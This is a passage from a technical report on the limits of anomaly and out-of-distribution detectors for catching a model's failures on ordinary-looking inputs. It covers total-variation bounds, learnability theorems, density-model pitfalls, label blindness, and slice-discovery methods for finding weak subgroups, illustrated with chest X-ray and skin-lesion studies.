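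## Working out what an anomaly score can and cannot see

A monitor's performance depends first on what it measures. If the inputs a model handles badly produce the same measurements as those it handles well, no formula or threshold can separate the two groups. If the measurements partly overlap, the amount of overlap limits how well any score can separate them.

### A ceiling for every score

Let *p(x)* be the density of a measurement *x* among inputs that the model handles well, and *q(x)* its density among a failing group. The measurement can be a single number, a list of features or the whole image. A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm for some set *A* of values. Recall is then the share of *q* inside *A*, and the false positive rate is the share of *p* there, so

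$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} = \int_A (q-p)\,dx \;\le\; \int_{q>p} (q-p)\,dx = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |q-p|\,dx$$

The inequality holds because the middle integral includes every point where *q − p* is positive and none where it is negative. The last step holds because both densities integrate to one, so the positive and negative parts of *q − p* have equal area. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. A monitor reaches this upper bound by raising an alarm exactly where *q* is larger than *p*.

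At a total variation (TV) distance of 0.1, a monitor with a false positive rate of 5% cannot have a recall above 15%. AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is 0.595 here.

Computing features or a score from *x* can shrink this distance but never increase it, because any alarm rule based on them is also a rule based on *x*. If one stage of a network erases a difference, later stages can't recover it.

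### A failing group in the middle of the data

Suppose a monitor measures one number for each input. Among inputs the model handles well, this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Among inputs it handles badly, the number follows N(0, 0.5²), so their values tend to be closer to 0 than those of the well-handled inputs.

A standard detector flags values far from the centre. Its AUROC is the chance that a failing input lies farther out than a good one:

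$$P(|0.5\,Z_1| > |Z_2|) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.5) \approx 0.30$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent draws from N(0, 1). This is worse than guessing. With the threshold at 1.96, which gives a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches about one failing input in 11,000.

The best test on *x* flags values near the centre instead. The ratio *q/p* equals 2 exp(−1.5*x*²), which is above 1 when |*x*| is below about 0.68. Flagging that interval gives a recall of 82.6% and a false positive rate of 50.3%. The difference, 0.32, is the total variation distance between *p* and *q*, so no test that uses *x* alone can achieve a larger one. The best possible AUROC is 0.70, which is 1 − 0.30. If this group were the hidden subgroup of the invented deployment, with 1,000 of the 100,000 daily inputs, the monitor would raise about 50,000 alarms a day and catch 826 of the 1,000.

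We now add a second measurement, *y*, which follows N(0, 1) among good inputs and N(3, 1) in the failing group. Flagging values of *y* above 2.33 catches 75% of the failing inputs with a false positive rate of 1%. In the same deployment, this rule raises 750 correct alarms and 990 false ones. The failing group has not changed and the new rule is as simple as the old one, so the improvement comes entirely from the information in *y*.

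A second measurement can help even if it is useless by itself. Suppose *x* and *y* each follow N(0, 1) in both groups, but their correlation is 0.99 among good inputs and 0 among failing ones. Neither *x* nor *y* alone separates the groups, but |*x* − *y*| separates them with an AUROC of 0.94. Winkler's comparison of this year's survey return with last year's uses the same principle.

### Inside the training data, or on top of good inputs

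A failing group can lie inside the support of the training data, roughly the region where its values can occur, and still be detectable. Suppose that ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model fails on everything between 0.40 and 0.41 and on nothing else. Because the density is flat, a density score gives every input the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. A monitor that flags the interval from 0.40 to 0.41 is perfect, because the failing inputs and the rest do not overlap (their total variation distance is 1). To build it, the builder only needs to know where the interval lies, which labelled errors could show.

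A harder problem arises when failing inputs overlap with well-handled ones. If both kinds get the same value on a measurement, any decision based on that value will be wrong about some of them, however many labels the builder collects. Telling them apart requires a different measurement.

The overlap between inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong depends on what information the monitor keeps about each input. If the full input determines the correct answer, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the two groups never overlap in the raw data. They start to overlap when the monitor reduces the input to a few numbers. Sometimes even the full input doesn't determine the correct answer. For example, two patients with indistinguishable scans may have different diseases, and then no measurement of the scan removes the overlap.

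### What an algorithm can learn from ordinary data alone

The calculations above assumed that both distributions are known, but a typical detector learns only from ordinary data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated when ordinary data is enough. They used the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm succeeds if the rule it learns gets as close as desired to the best available rule as its training set grows.

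Let α be the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs at deployment. A rule *h* that classifies ordinary inputs and flags foreign ones has the risk

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in}(h) + \alpha\,R_{out}(h)$$

where $R_{in}$ measures its mistakes on ordinary inputs, including needless alarms, and $R_{out}$ measures its failures to flag foreign ones. The training set contains no foreign inputs, so the algorithm has no evidence about α and must find a rule that is nearly best for every α. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

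$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{out}(h)$$

where inf is the lowest value that the available rules can approach. In words, the rules must be able to do their best on ordinary and foreign inputs at the same time.

This condition fails when the two kinds of input overlap. A rule that classifies well and never flags an input can bring $R_{in}$ to zero, and a rule that flags everything brings $R_{out}$ to zero, so the right side is zero. But every rule makes mistakes on at least one kind of input in the region where both occur, so the left side stays above zero.

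The argument assumes that the two distributions overlap on more than a negligible set, that the available rules can reach zero risk on each kind of input separately, and that α is unknown. It leads to the impossibility theorem that no algorithm can learn OOD detection across all possible pairs of ordinary and foreign distributions, unless its rules allow only one way to divide inputs into ordinary and foreign. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, which does not depend on α, because the best ranking against one kind of foreign input may be poor against another.

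These worst-case results concern an algorithm that has to cope with every possible foreign distribution, so an algorithm could still succeed on a particular one. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results under narrower conditions, which apply, for example, to images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of success. Uniform learning requires one sample size that is sufficient for every pair of distributions under consideration. Non-uniform learning lets the necessary sample size depend on the pair. They assumed that ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap and examined what else is necessary:

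| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size separates the two supports | Possible | Possible if the ordinary support has a known maximum width |
| One of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Possible | Possible if the ordinary support has a known maximum width |
| The ordinary support is convex, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
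| The ordinary support is convex and the ordinary distribution has a density | Possible | Impossible |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. Even without overlap, a finite sample is consistent with too many foreign distributions.

The algorithm for the second row draws a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to the known gap, and flags any input outside all the balls. This is equivalent to the familiar method of thresholding the distance to the nearest training example, so the theorem gives such detectors some justification. But embedded inputs lie among ordinary data by definition, so the gap is missing in the cases this report is about.

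Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that the impossibility under overlap depends on α being unknown. With a known α, an algorithm can sometimes learn the best available rule, although that rule still makes errors and may be of little use. In the Gaussian example, if missed failures and false alarms count equally, raising an alarm reduces the expected number of errors only where α*q* exceeds (1 − α)*p*. The ratio *q/p* never exceeds 2, so unless more than a third of inputs belong to the failing group, the rule with the fewest errors never raises an alarm, and an algorithm that learns it meets the definition of success without detecting any failures.

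None of these theorems applies to a builder who has examples of the failures. Members of a hidden subgroup, for instance, were in the training set, and the builder can look up which of them the model got wrong. Such a builder doesn't have to learn from ordinary data alone, though the total variation ceiling still applies.

### Why a perfect density model can rank inputs wrongly

Density scores did badly in the Gaussian example even though the density was known exactly, and practical density models show the same reversal. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a generative network trained on pictures of clothing, with the network's likelihood as the score. This score detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998 but handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 0.165, which means it rated a handwritten digit as more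 ordinary than a piece of clothing in about five comparisons out of six. Correcting the score for each image's complexity raised the AUROC for handwritten digits to 0.932 but lowered it for random noise from 1.000 to 0.490.

One explanation is that such networks estimate density badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that better estimates would not be enough, because density depends on the units and coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function *f* re-describes each input, the density becomes

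$$p_{new}(f(x)) = p(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much *f* stretches space near *x*. Stretching spreads the data out and lowers its density, while squeezing raises it. The inputs are unchanged, and *f* loses no information about them.

In the Gaussian example, the AUROC depends on the choice of coordinates, even with a perfect density model. Replacing each *x* with the share of good inputs below it makes the good inputs uniformly distributed, so their density is 1 everywhere and the AUROC rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Coordinates that give the centre a low density and the edges a high one raise it to 0.70. The total variation distance stays at 0.32 throughout, because it depends on how *q* compares with *p* at each point, and changing coordinates rescales both densities there by the same factor.

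Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost complete. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier even when the data must remain standard Gaussian.

Their example is an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. The white pixels are about 1,000 times rarer, but the near-black ones are spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times as large, so the two densities are equal. The only pixels with a lower density are a particular dark grey that nobody would notice, so a density detector flags those but not the white ones.

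A common alternative to scoring an input by its density is to test its typicality, or whether it resembles most samples. Almost all samples from a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about 10 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but samples are unlikely to fall near it, so a test based on distance from the centre would flag it. Li and colleagues object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the choice of distance is arbitrary. A test based on the average of the coordinates would pass the centre and flag the point whose coordinates are all 1, even though that point is at the typical distance of 10.

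A better density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues take ordinary data from N(0, 1), foreign data from N(2, 1) and a density model N(μ, 1). The model fits best at μ = 0, where its AUROC is 0.86. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the fit gets steadily worse, but the AUROC rises to 0.92 because the score flags large positive values, which is where the foreign data lie. Li and colleagues also found this effect in a real network's features. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance in Mahalanobis distance with a trivial one, the density model fitted ordinary ImageNet features worse but detected foreign images better.

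A detector needs the ratio *q/p*, which does not depend on coordinates. Estimating it requires some assumption about *q*, because for any rule with a 5% false positive rate, there is a possible group of failing inputs that the rule would miss entirely. Le Lan and Dinh report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reached a similar conclusion in 2021, that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution. The two groups disagree about why detectors fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues assume that real outliers lie outside the support of the ordinary data, so they blame poor density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because adding even slight Gaussian noise to two image datasets makes their supports overlap. For embedded inputs, better density estimates are unlikely to be enough on their own.

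Reconstruction scores have a related weakness. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs of textures and used an image generator trained on ImageNet to restore them. The generator often restored them accurately even though it had never trained on the texture dataset, so its reconstruction error was a poor sign that the textures came from outside its training data.

### When the features lack the difference, or bury it

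Most detectors use features from a trained classifier, and those features may not preserve the difference the detector needs. In the experiment where Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, the classifier was 95% accurate on its own three classes, yet the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

To measure this loss in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and gave each an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on examples of both ordinary and foreign features, which no real detector would have, and then used to sort new ones. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder foreign images from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as an irreducible error for every detector that uses those features. This is a slight overstatement, since a non-linear classifier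 might find a difference that a linear one misses. The true limit is the total variation distance between the two sets of features, which is hard to measure.

Features can also contain the difference but bury it. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviation in every direction, including the many directions that have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose that a failing group differs from ordinary data by three standard deviations in one direction and not at all in the others. Assuming independent Gaussian features, the AUROC of the distance falls as irrelevant directions accumulate:

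| Directions in the distance | Approximate AUROC |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 0.76 |
| 512 | 0.58 |

The informative direction is present in every row. With 512 directions, random variation in the other 511 swamps it.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in their ImageNet classifiers. They kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that best separated each foreign dataset from the ordinary images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it removed nearly all of the error that the oracle had shown to be avoidable. But in one network, the 32 directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on two others. A builder therefore needs examples of the failures to make this selection.

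### Uncertainty about the label

Confidence scores miss any information that the features have lost, because a network computes its logits from its features. They also lose further information, since softmax probabilities over *K* classes depend on only *K* − 1 combinations of the features. Finally, they measure label uncertainty, which can be high for ordinary inputs and low for foreign ones.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be correct and the classifier's uncertainty is justified. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, unfamiliar images of striped textures received as much confidence as ordinary photographs, and every confidence score they tried separated the two about as well as guessing. After being trained to tell cars from trucks, a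 small network labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

The next table gives the share of foreign images that maximum softmax probability (MSP) missed when 5% of ordinary images raised an alarm. The foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD (classes absent from the training set), a collection of textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
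|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 55% | 63% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

The last network, a very large one trained on internet-scale data, missed far fewer images than the others but still missed about half.

The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same false positive rate, confidence scores missed about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. That dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of these pairs correctly, which would make those misses harmless.

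### Hybrids, outlier examples, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues found that one of the usual remedies, adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP, helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. When a failing input resembles ordinary data in both features and logits, adding the two scores does not help detect it.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of foreign examples. It improved detection on most tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the foreign examples used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%, because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar images, including ones it could have classified.

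Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. One network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then classified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. An ensemble measures it by how much the predictions of several trained networks differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, while foreign inputs remain just as foreign. With unlimited ordinary data, all the plausible models would agree and the signal would vanish. They tested this on a classifier with fixed features and a Bayesian final layer, and detection got worse as the training set grew.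 But their experiment covered only models that shared one set of features. The members of an ensemble can each learn different features, so a difference between foreign and ordinary inputs that is lost in one network may survive in another.

Larger networks and broader training data helped more consistently, because they produce more varied features. Progress was slow on the hardest images, and the oracle's error was still above 5% even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2. Some smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K showed a sudden improvement in detection, while their accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. ImageNet-21K includes the classes from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so these networks had already learned features for the supposedly foreign inputs.

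### Label blindness

Detectors that learn without labels train a network on a substitute task, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, and then measure distances in its features. Yang and colleagues, who introduced adjacent OOD inputs, prove that such a detector must fail if the substitute task is unrelated to the labels. They call this label blindness.

The proof uses mutual information, *I(a; b)*, which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b* and is zero when the two are independent. Suppose that an input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a photograph of a face, $x_1$ might be the shape of the head and the lighting, and $x_2$ the expression. The substitute task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, while the label $y_2$, the name of the expression, depends only on $x_2$. Training looks for features *z* that contain everything needed for the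 task and minimize

$$L = I(x_1 x_2;\, z) - \beta\, I(z;\, y_1)$$

The first term penalizes the amount of information in the features, and the second rewards information that is useful for the task. Information about the expression would increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best features contain none, and $I(x_2; z) = 0$.

The training set contains only some of the expressions. Because expression is independent of head shape and lighting, selecting photographs by expression does not change the distribution of head shapes and lighting. Familiar and new expressions therefore produce the same distribution of features. Their total variation distance is zero, and every score computed from the features has an AUROC of 0.5.

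Features are rarely completely independent of the label, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover features that contain a little information about it. The inequality gives a minimum error rate for guessing the label from the features. When the label is one of seven equally common expressions, the minimum is 86% if the features contain no information about it, 51% if they contain half a bit and 34% if they contain one bit.

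The theorem also assumes that training discards everything the task does not need. Real networks only approximate this, so how blind they are is a question for experiments. The adjacent OOD benchmark, with its withheld classes, provides them. Yang and colleagues used photographs of faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food, and repeated each test with three different splits. The AUROCs were:

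| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP of a classifier trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| SimCLR features, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Rotation features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

SimCLR trains a network without labels by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. The detectors trained without labels performed as close to chance on cars as on faces. The classifier trained with labels did better, but its maximum softmax probability (MSP) score missed 88% of the new expressions at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary faces.

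An ordinary benchmark would have hidden the problem. The SimCLR detector with nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.520 on new expressions, but the same kind of detector reached 0.997 when distinguishing faces from the objects in CIFAR-10, because head shape and lighting are enough for that task.

### Features that happen to carry the difference

Label blindness depends on how well the features match the labels, and some features match by chance or design. The classes in CIFAR-10 look very different from one another, so features that help recognize two copies of the same airplane image also help distinguish an airplane from a frog. SimCLR detectors reached an AUROC of 0.776 on withheld CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 0.853 for MSP.

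Zero-shot detectors show the dependence most clearly. They reuse a model trained on a large collection of captioned images, without further training on the task. Yang and colleagues tested one called CLIPN with three scoring methods. Its AUROC ranged from 0.650 to 0.811 on cars and from 0.709 to 0.849 on food, so its best results beat the classifier trained with labels. On faces, its AUROC was only 0.442 to 0.587.

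The captions in CLIPN's pretraining collection may explain these results. Many pictures are captioned with the make and model of a car, so CLIPN's features distinguish car models. Pictures captioned "angry" often contain no face, and one shows a fist. The theorem does not apply to CLIPN, since captions are a kind of label, but here too detection worked only where the features captured the relevant difference.

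In some uses, it does no harm if an anomaly score misses adjacent OOD inputs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect any disease, which does not need to flag a disease as new. Such inputs may also be impossible in practice if the set of classes is closed, as with aircraft from the Second World War.

A builder with some labelled failures can adapt the oracle experiment to check a monitor's features. They can train a classifier on those features alone to separate failing inputs from well-handled ones, then test it on cases it has not seen. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's recall minus its false positive rate is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions. A high value shows that the features can distinguish the two groups, even if the monitor's current score does not. A low value is weaker evidence that they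 cannot, since a more flexible classifier or more examples might do better, but it is a good reason to try other features before adjusting the threshold.

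## Finding groups of ordinary-looking inputs that the model handles badly

A builder needs examples of the failures to check a monitor's features or measure its recall, but a hidden subgroup has no label to search by. Labelled validation data show which inputs the model got wrong. The builder must then work out what some of those inputs have in common and check that the model does badly on inputs of that kind.

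### Three procedures for finding hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three procedures on medical images. All three need extra labels only for the test images, not the training set.

In schema completion, an expert lists the kinds of case within each class in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures used to test a detector with an AUROC of 0.994. The detector's recall (sensitivity) was 0.981 overall but only 0.900 on the 38 subtle fractures. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, of which about 4 were subtle, so subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses. With only 38 cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall on subtle fractures is wide, from about 0.76 to 0.96, but it still lies below the overall recall. Schema completion can only find groups that the expert thinks of beforehand, and a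 new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete.

In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This doesn't require a list of groups in advance, but the expert is unlikely to notice a pattern if a rare group contributes only two or three errors.

Algorithmic measurement uses clustering to find candidate groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied *k*-means, which divides points into *k* clusters around *k* centres, to the features of all test images in one class, with *k* from 2 to 5. For each *k*, they picked the two clusters, each with more than 100 images, whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. A person still has to look at the images and decide what distinguishes the two clusters.

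### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Error auditing produced the study's best-known result. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible for every collapsed lung in the test set.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Precision |
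|---|---:|---:|
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUROC for all collapsed lungs together was 0.87. Most positive cases showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, and the model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. The overall AUROC therefore mainly reflected performance on patients who already had a diagnosis. These patients gain little from an automatic alert, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

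Clustering partly recovered this group. Drains were visible in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster. The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The model's AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But images showing the disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, a difference too small to notice.

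The chest-drain study demonstrates a model failure, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test whether an anomaly detector would catch it. A detector would probably have low recall, because the training data included collapsed lungs without drains, and a chest without a tube looks ordinary. Confirming this would require computing anomaly scores for the same images and comparing the scores of the cases the model missed with those of the cases it got right.

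According to *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), methods that look for individual out-of-distribution (OOD) images cannot detect changes in the mix of patients, and a test should instead compare two whole sets of images. If a group that the model handles badly grows from 1% to 3% of traffic, no single image becomes more unusual, but a batch of 1,000 images will contain about 30 from that group instead of 10, and a test on the batch may detect the difference. Such a test does not identify the images responsible, and it cannot detect a group whose share stays constant.

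### The steps of automated slice discovery

Researchers call a group of inputs with a shared property a slice, and the search for slices with many errors is slice discovery. Most methods use some version of these steps:

1. Run the model on labelled validation inputs, record its errors and convert each input into features. The features can come from the model itself or from a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images.
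2. Search the features for coherent regions where the error rate is high.
3. Look at typical members of each region and describe what they share, such as "stop signs in snow".
4. Collect fresh inputs that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them right, and compare the error rate with that of the rest of the class.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2022) explains why a network's features should differ between a weak subgroup and the rest of its class. The network's answer depends only on its features, so if two subgroups had the same distribution of features, the network would get both wrong equally often. The difference between two groups' error rates is at most the total variation distance between their feature distributions, which also limits a detector's recall minus its false positive rate. If the error rate is 40% in the weak subgroup and 1% in the rest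 of the class, that distance must be at least 0.39.

This guarantee applies within a class, but a deployed monitor doesn't have access to the true class. A missed collapsed lung may stand out from other collapsed lungs because its features resemble those of a healthy chest. Slice discovery uses the labels, so it can find a group of such cases even when no score on the same features could separate them from healthy patients.

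### Clustering within each class

GEORGE, a method from Sohoni and colleagues, clusters each class separately. It compresses the features, then chooses the number of clusters automatically. It also splits clusters further, because standard clustering often overlooked small groups. To test it, Sohoni and colleagues hid the subgroup labels of several datasets and checked how well the best-matching cluster recovered each weak subgroup. They measured precision, the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall, the share of the subgroup that falls in the cluster.

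| Weak subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten 8s among digits from 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Men among blond people | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Men among blond people, pretrained features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Benign skin lesions that had needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

GEORGE reached these levels in 80% of runs for the 8s, in 70% for the biopsied lesions and in every run for the rest. The classifier's AUROC on skin lesions was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied group, which the original labels did not mark.

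A cluster with low precision includes many inputs from outside the failing group, which makes the failure look milder than it is. The face classifier was right on 95.7% of all images but only 40.3% of the blond men. Its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, low enough to show a problem but well above its accuracy on blond men.

### Searching for errors and coherence together

Clustering groups inputs by similarity, and its clusters need not line up with the errors. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for both properties at once. They connect each validation input to its nearest neighbours in feature space, with $q_{ij}=1$ if input *j* is among the nearest neighbours of input *i* and 0 otherwise. Each input has a loss $l_i$, which is large when the model does badly on it, and receives a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The method chooses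 the weights that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

The first term favours inputs with high loss, and the second favours sets of inputs that are one another's neighbours. α limits the slice to a chosen share of the *n* inputs, and λ sets the weight given to coherence.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 886 benchmark settings, each with a trained model and a known weak slice. One of their measures was precision@10, the share of the ten inputs the method ranks as most typical of its slice that belong to the known slice. On rare slices, the method scored 61%, against 53% for Domino, an earlier method that clusters features together with labels and predictions. On slices that arise from a misleading correlation, it scored 47%, against 36% for Domino.

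The search needs only losses, so it also works for tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it found a slice of pedestrians photographed at night. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds objects, was 53.8% on that slice and 71.4% overall.

### Slices built from named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors of a concept bottleneck model, a type of model whose errors are easier to explain. The model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size and background, and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE identifies the concepts that most influenced the wrong answers and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts.

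The tests used four datasets, each with two known weak groups, and the results were averaged over five runs. When the model was trained one way, the method's precision@10 on bird photographs was 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino and 0.18 for GEORGE. The lead was smaller on cats and dogs, where the method scored 0.91, Domino 0.86 and GEORGE 0.84. When the model was trained another way, GEORGE did as well as the method on cats and dogs.

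The concepts also help to diagnose the cause of the errors. In a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, one slice consisted of 3s that the model had misclassified as 2s. In another slice, the model recognised both digits correctly but added them wrongly, because that pair rarely appeared in that colour in the training data. Training on more varied 3s would address the first fault, and adding more examples of the rare pair in that colour would address the second.

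CB-SLICE requires concept labels and cannot name a concept missing from them. It also clusters only errors, so a slice does not show how often the model succeeds on similar inputs. For instance, the bird model was right on about 80% of land birds photographed on water, although these were a known weak group. The error rate on similar inputs has to come from the fourth step of slice discovery.

### Starting from a hypothesis

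Another approach is to propose descriptions first and then test them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors. A language model uses general knowledge and captions of sample images to suggest conditions that might cause errors, such as a person partly hiding a bicycle. A second model, which handles both images and text, rates from 0 to 1 how well each object fits the condition. GH-ESD keeps the condition if errors are more frequent among objects that fit it better.

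For the test, experts defined 21 weak groups of detection errors in about 12,000 photographs, and annotators matched objects to them. GH-ESD reached a precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of descriptive tags. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups, of which 74% matched a known weak group, and covered 90% of the known groups. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, and covered 71%.

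The benchmark was easier than real data because its builders removed scattered mistakes by replacing every model error outside the defined groups with the correct answer. The main trend test uses the steepest slope it finds in any window of the data, which can be steep by chance. A version based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many hypotheses, performed about equally well and is the safer choice.

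### Asking a person about uncertain cases

When someone already suspects that a slice exists, a few well-chosen labels can establish its boundary. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea using features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A small classifier learns from a few comments an annotator has marked as inside or outside the slice. It then selects the comments it is least certain about, the annotator labels those, and the process repeats.

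The data were online comments labelled for toxicity. For a slice based on the reaction "disagree", the best classifier predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Even a simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels for slices about identities, such as comments about women or Christians. But its predictions for some slices based on readers' reactions barely improved before 1,000 labels, probably because the comments in those slices share fewer words.

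The slices were existing categories, so the experiment measured how little effort it takes to train a classifier to recognize a known group, not whether the process discovers groups that the language model handles badly. Accuracy can also overstate a classifier's performance when the slice is rare. If a slice contains 1% of comments, a classifier that labels every comment as outside it is 99% accurate.

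Comparing scores across papers also requires care. On the same collection of bird photographs, Domino's precision@10 is 1.00 in GH-ESD's comparison and between 0.53 and 0.72 in CB-SLICE's. One likely reason is the choice of validation set. The official validation set lacks the misleading link between bird and background, so weak groups are common in it. Konforti and colleagues drew theirs from the training data, where weak groups are rare. That is closer to the situation of someone searching for embedded inputs.

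### Missing patient records

Hospitals often audit a model by recorded attributes such as age and sex, but these attributes may be missing or have little to do with the model's errors. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) modified Domino to group images without their true labels, though measuring accuracy within each group still requires labels. They compared 15 discovered groups with groups based on recorded attributes. On chest X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. None of the 20 recorded attributes revealed a group with accuracy that low.

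The most extreme result came from skin lesions, where the model was 5% accurate on a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. That is about 37 correct answers out of 738, so at least 684 of the errors were benign lesions that the model called malignant. These false alarms matter to a clinic, but they are a different problem from missed cancers. The clustering gave a large weight to the model's own predictions, so it may have done little more than gather the lesions that the model called malignant, in a dataset where almost none are.

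In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to recover the missing attributes from the images. Their system, CAPRA, predicts attributes such as age band and image quality. It uses a small set of images with known attributes to adjust its probabilities to match how often it is right. Auditors can then compare the model's accuracy across the predicted groups. On photographs of the retina, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the metadata were available.

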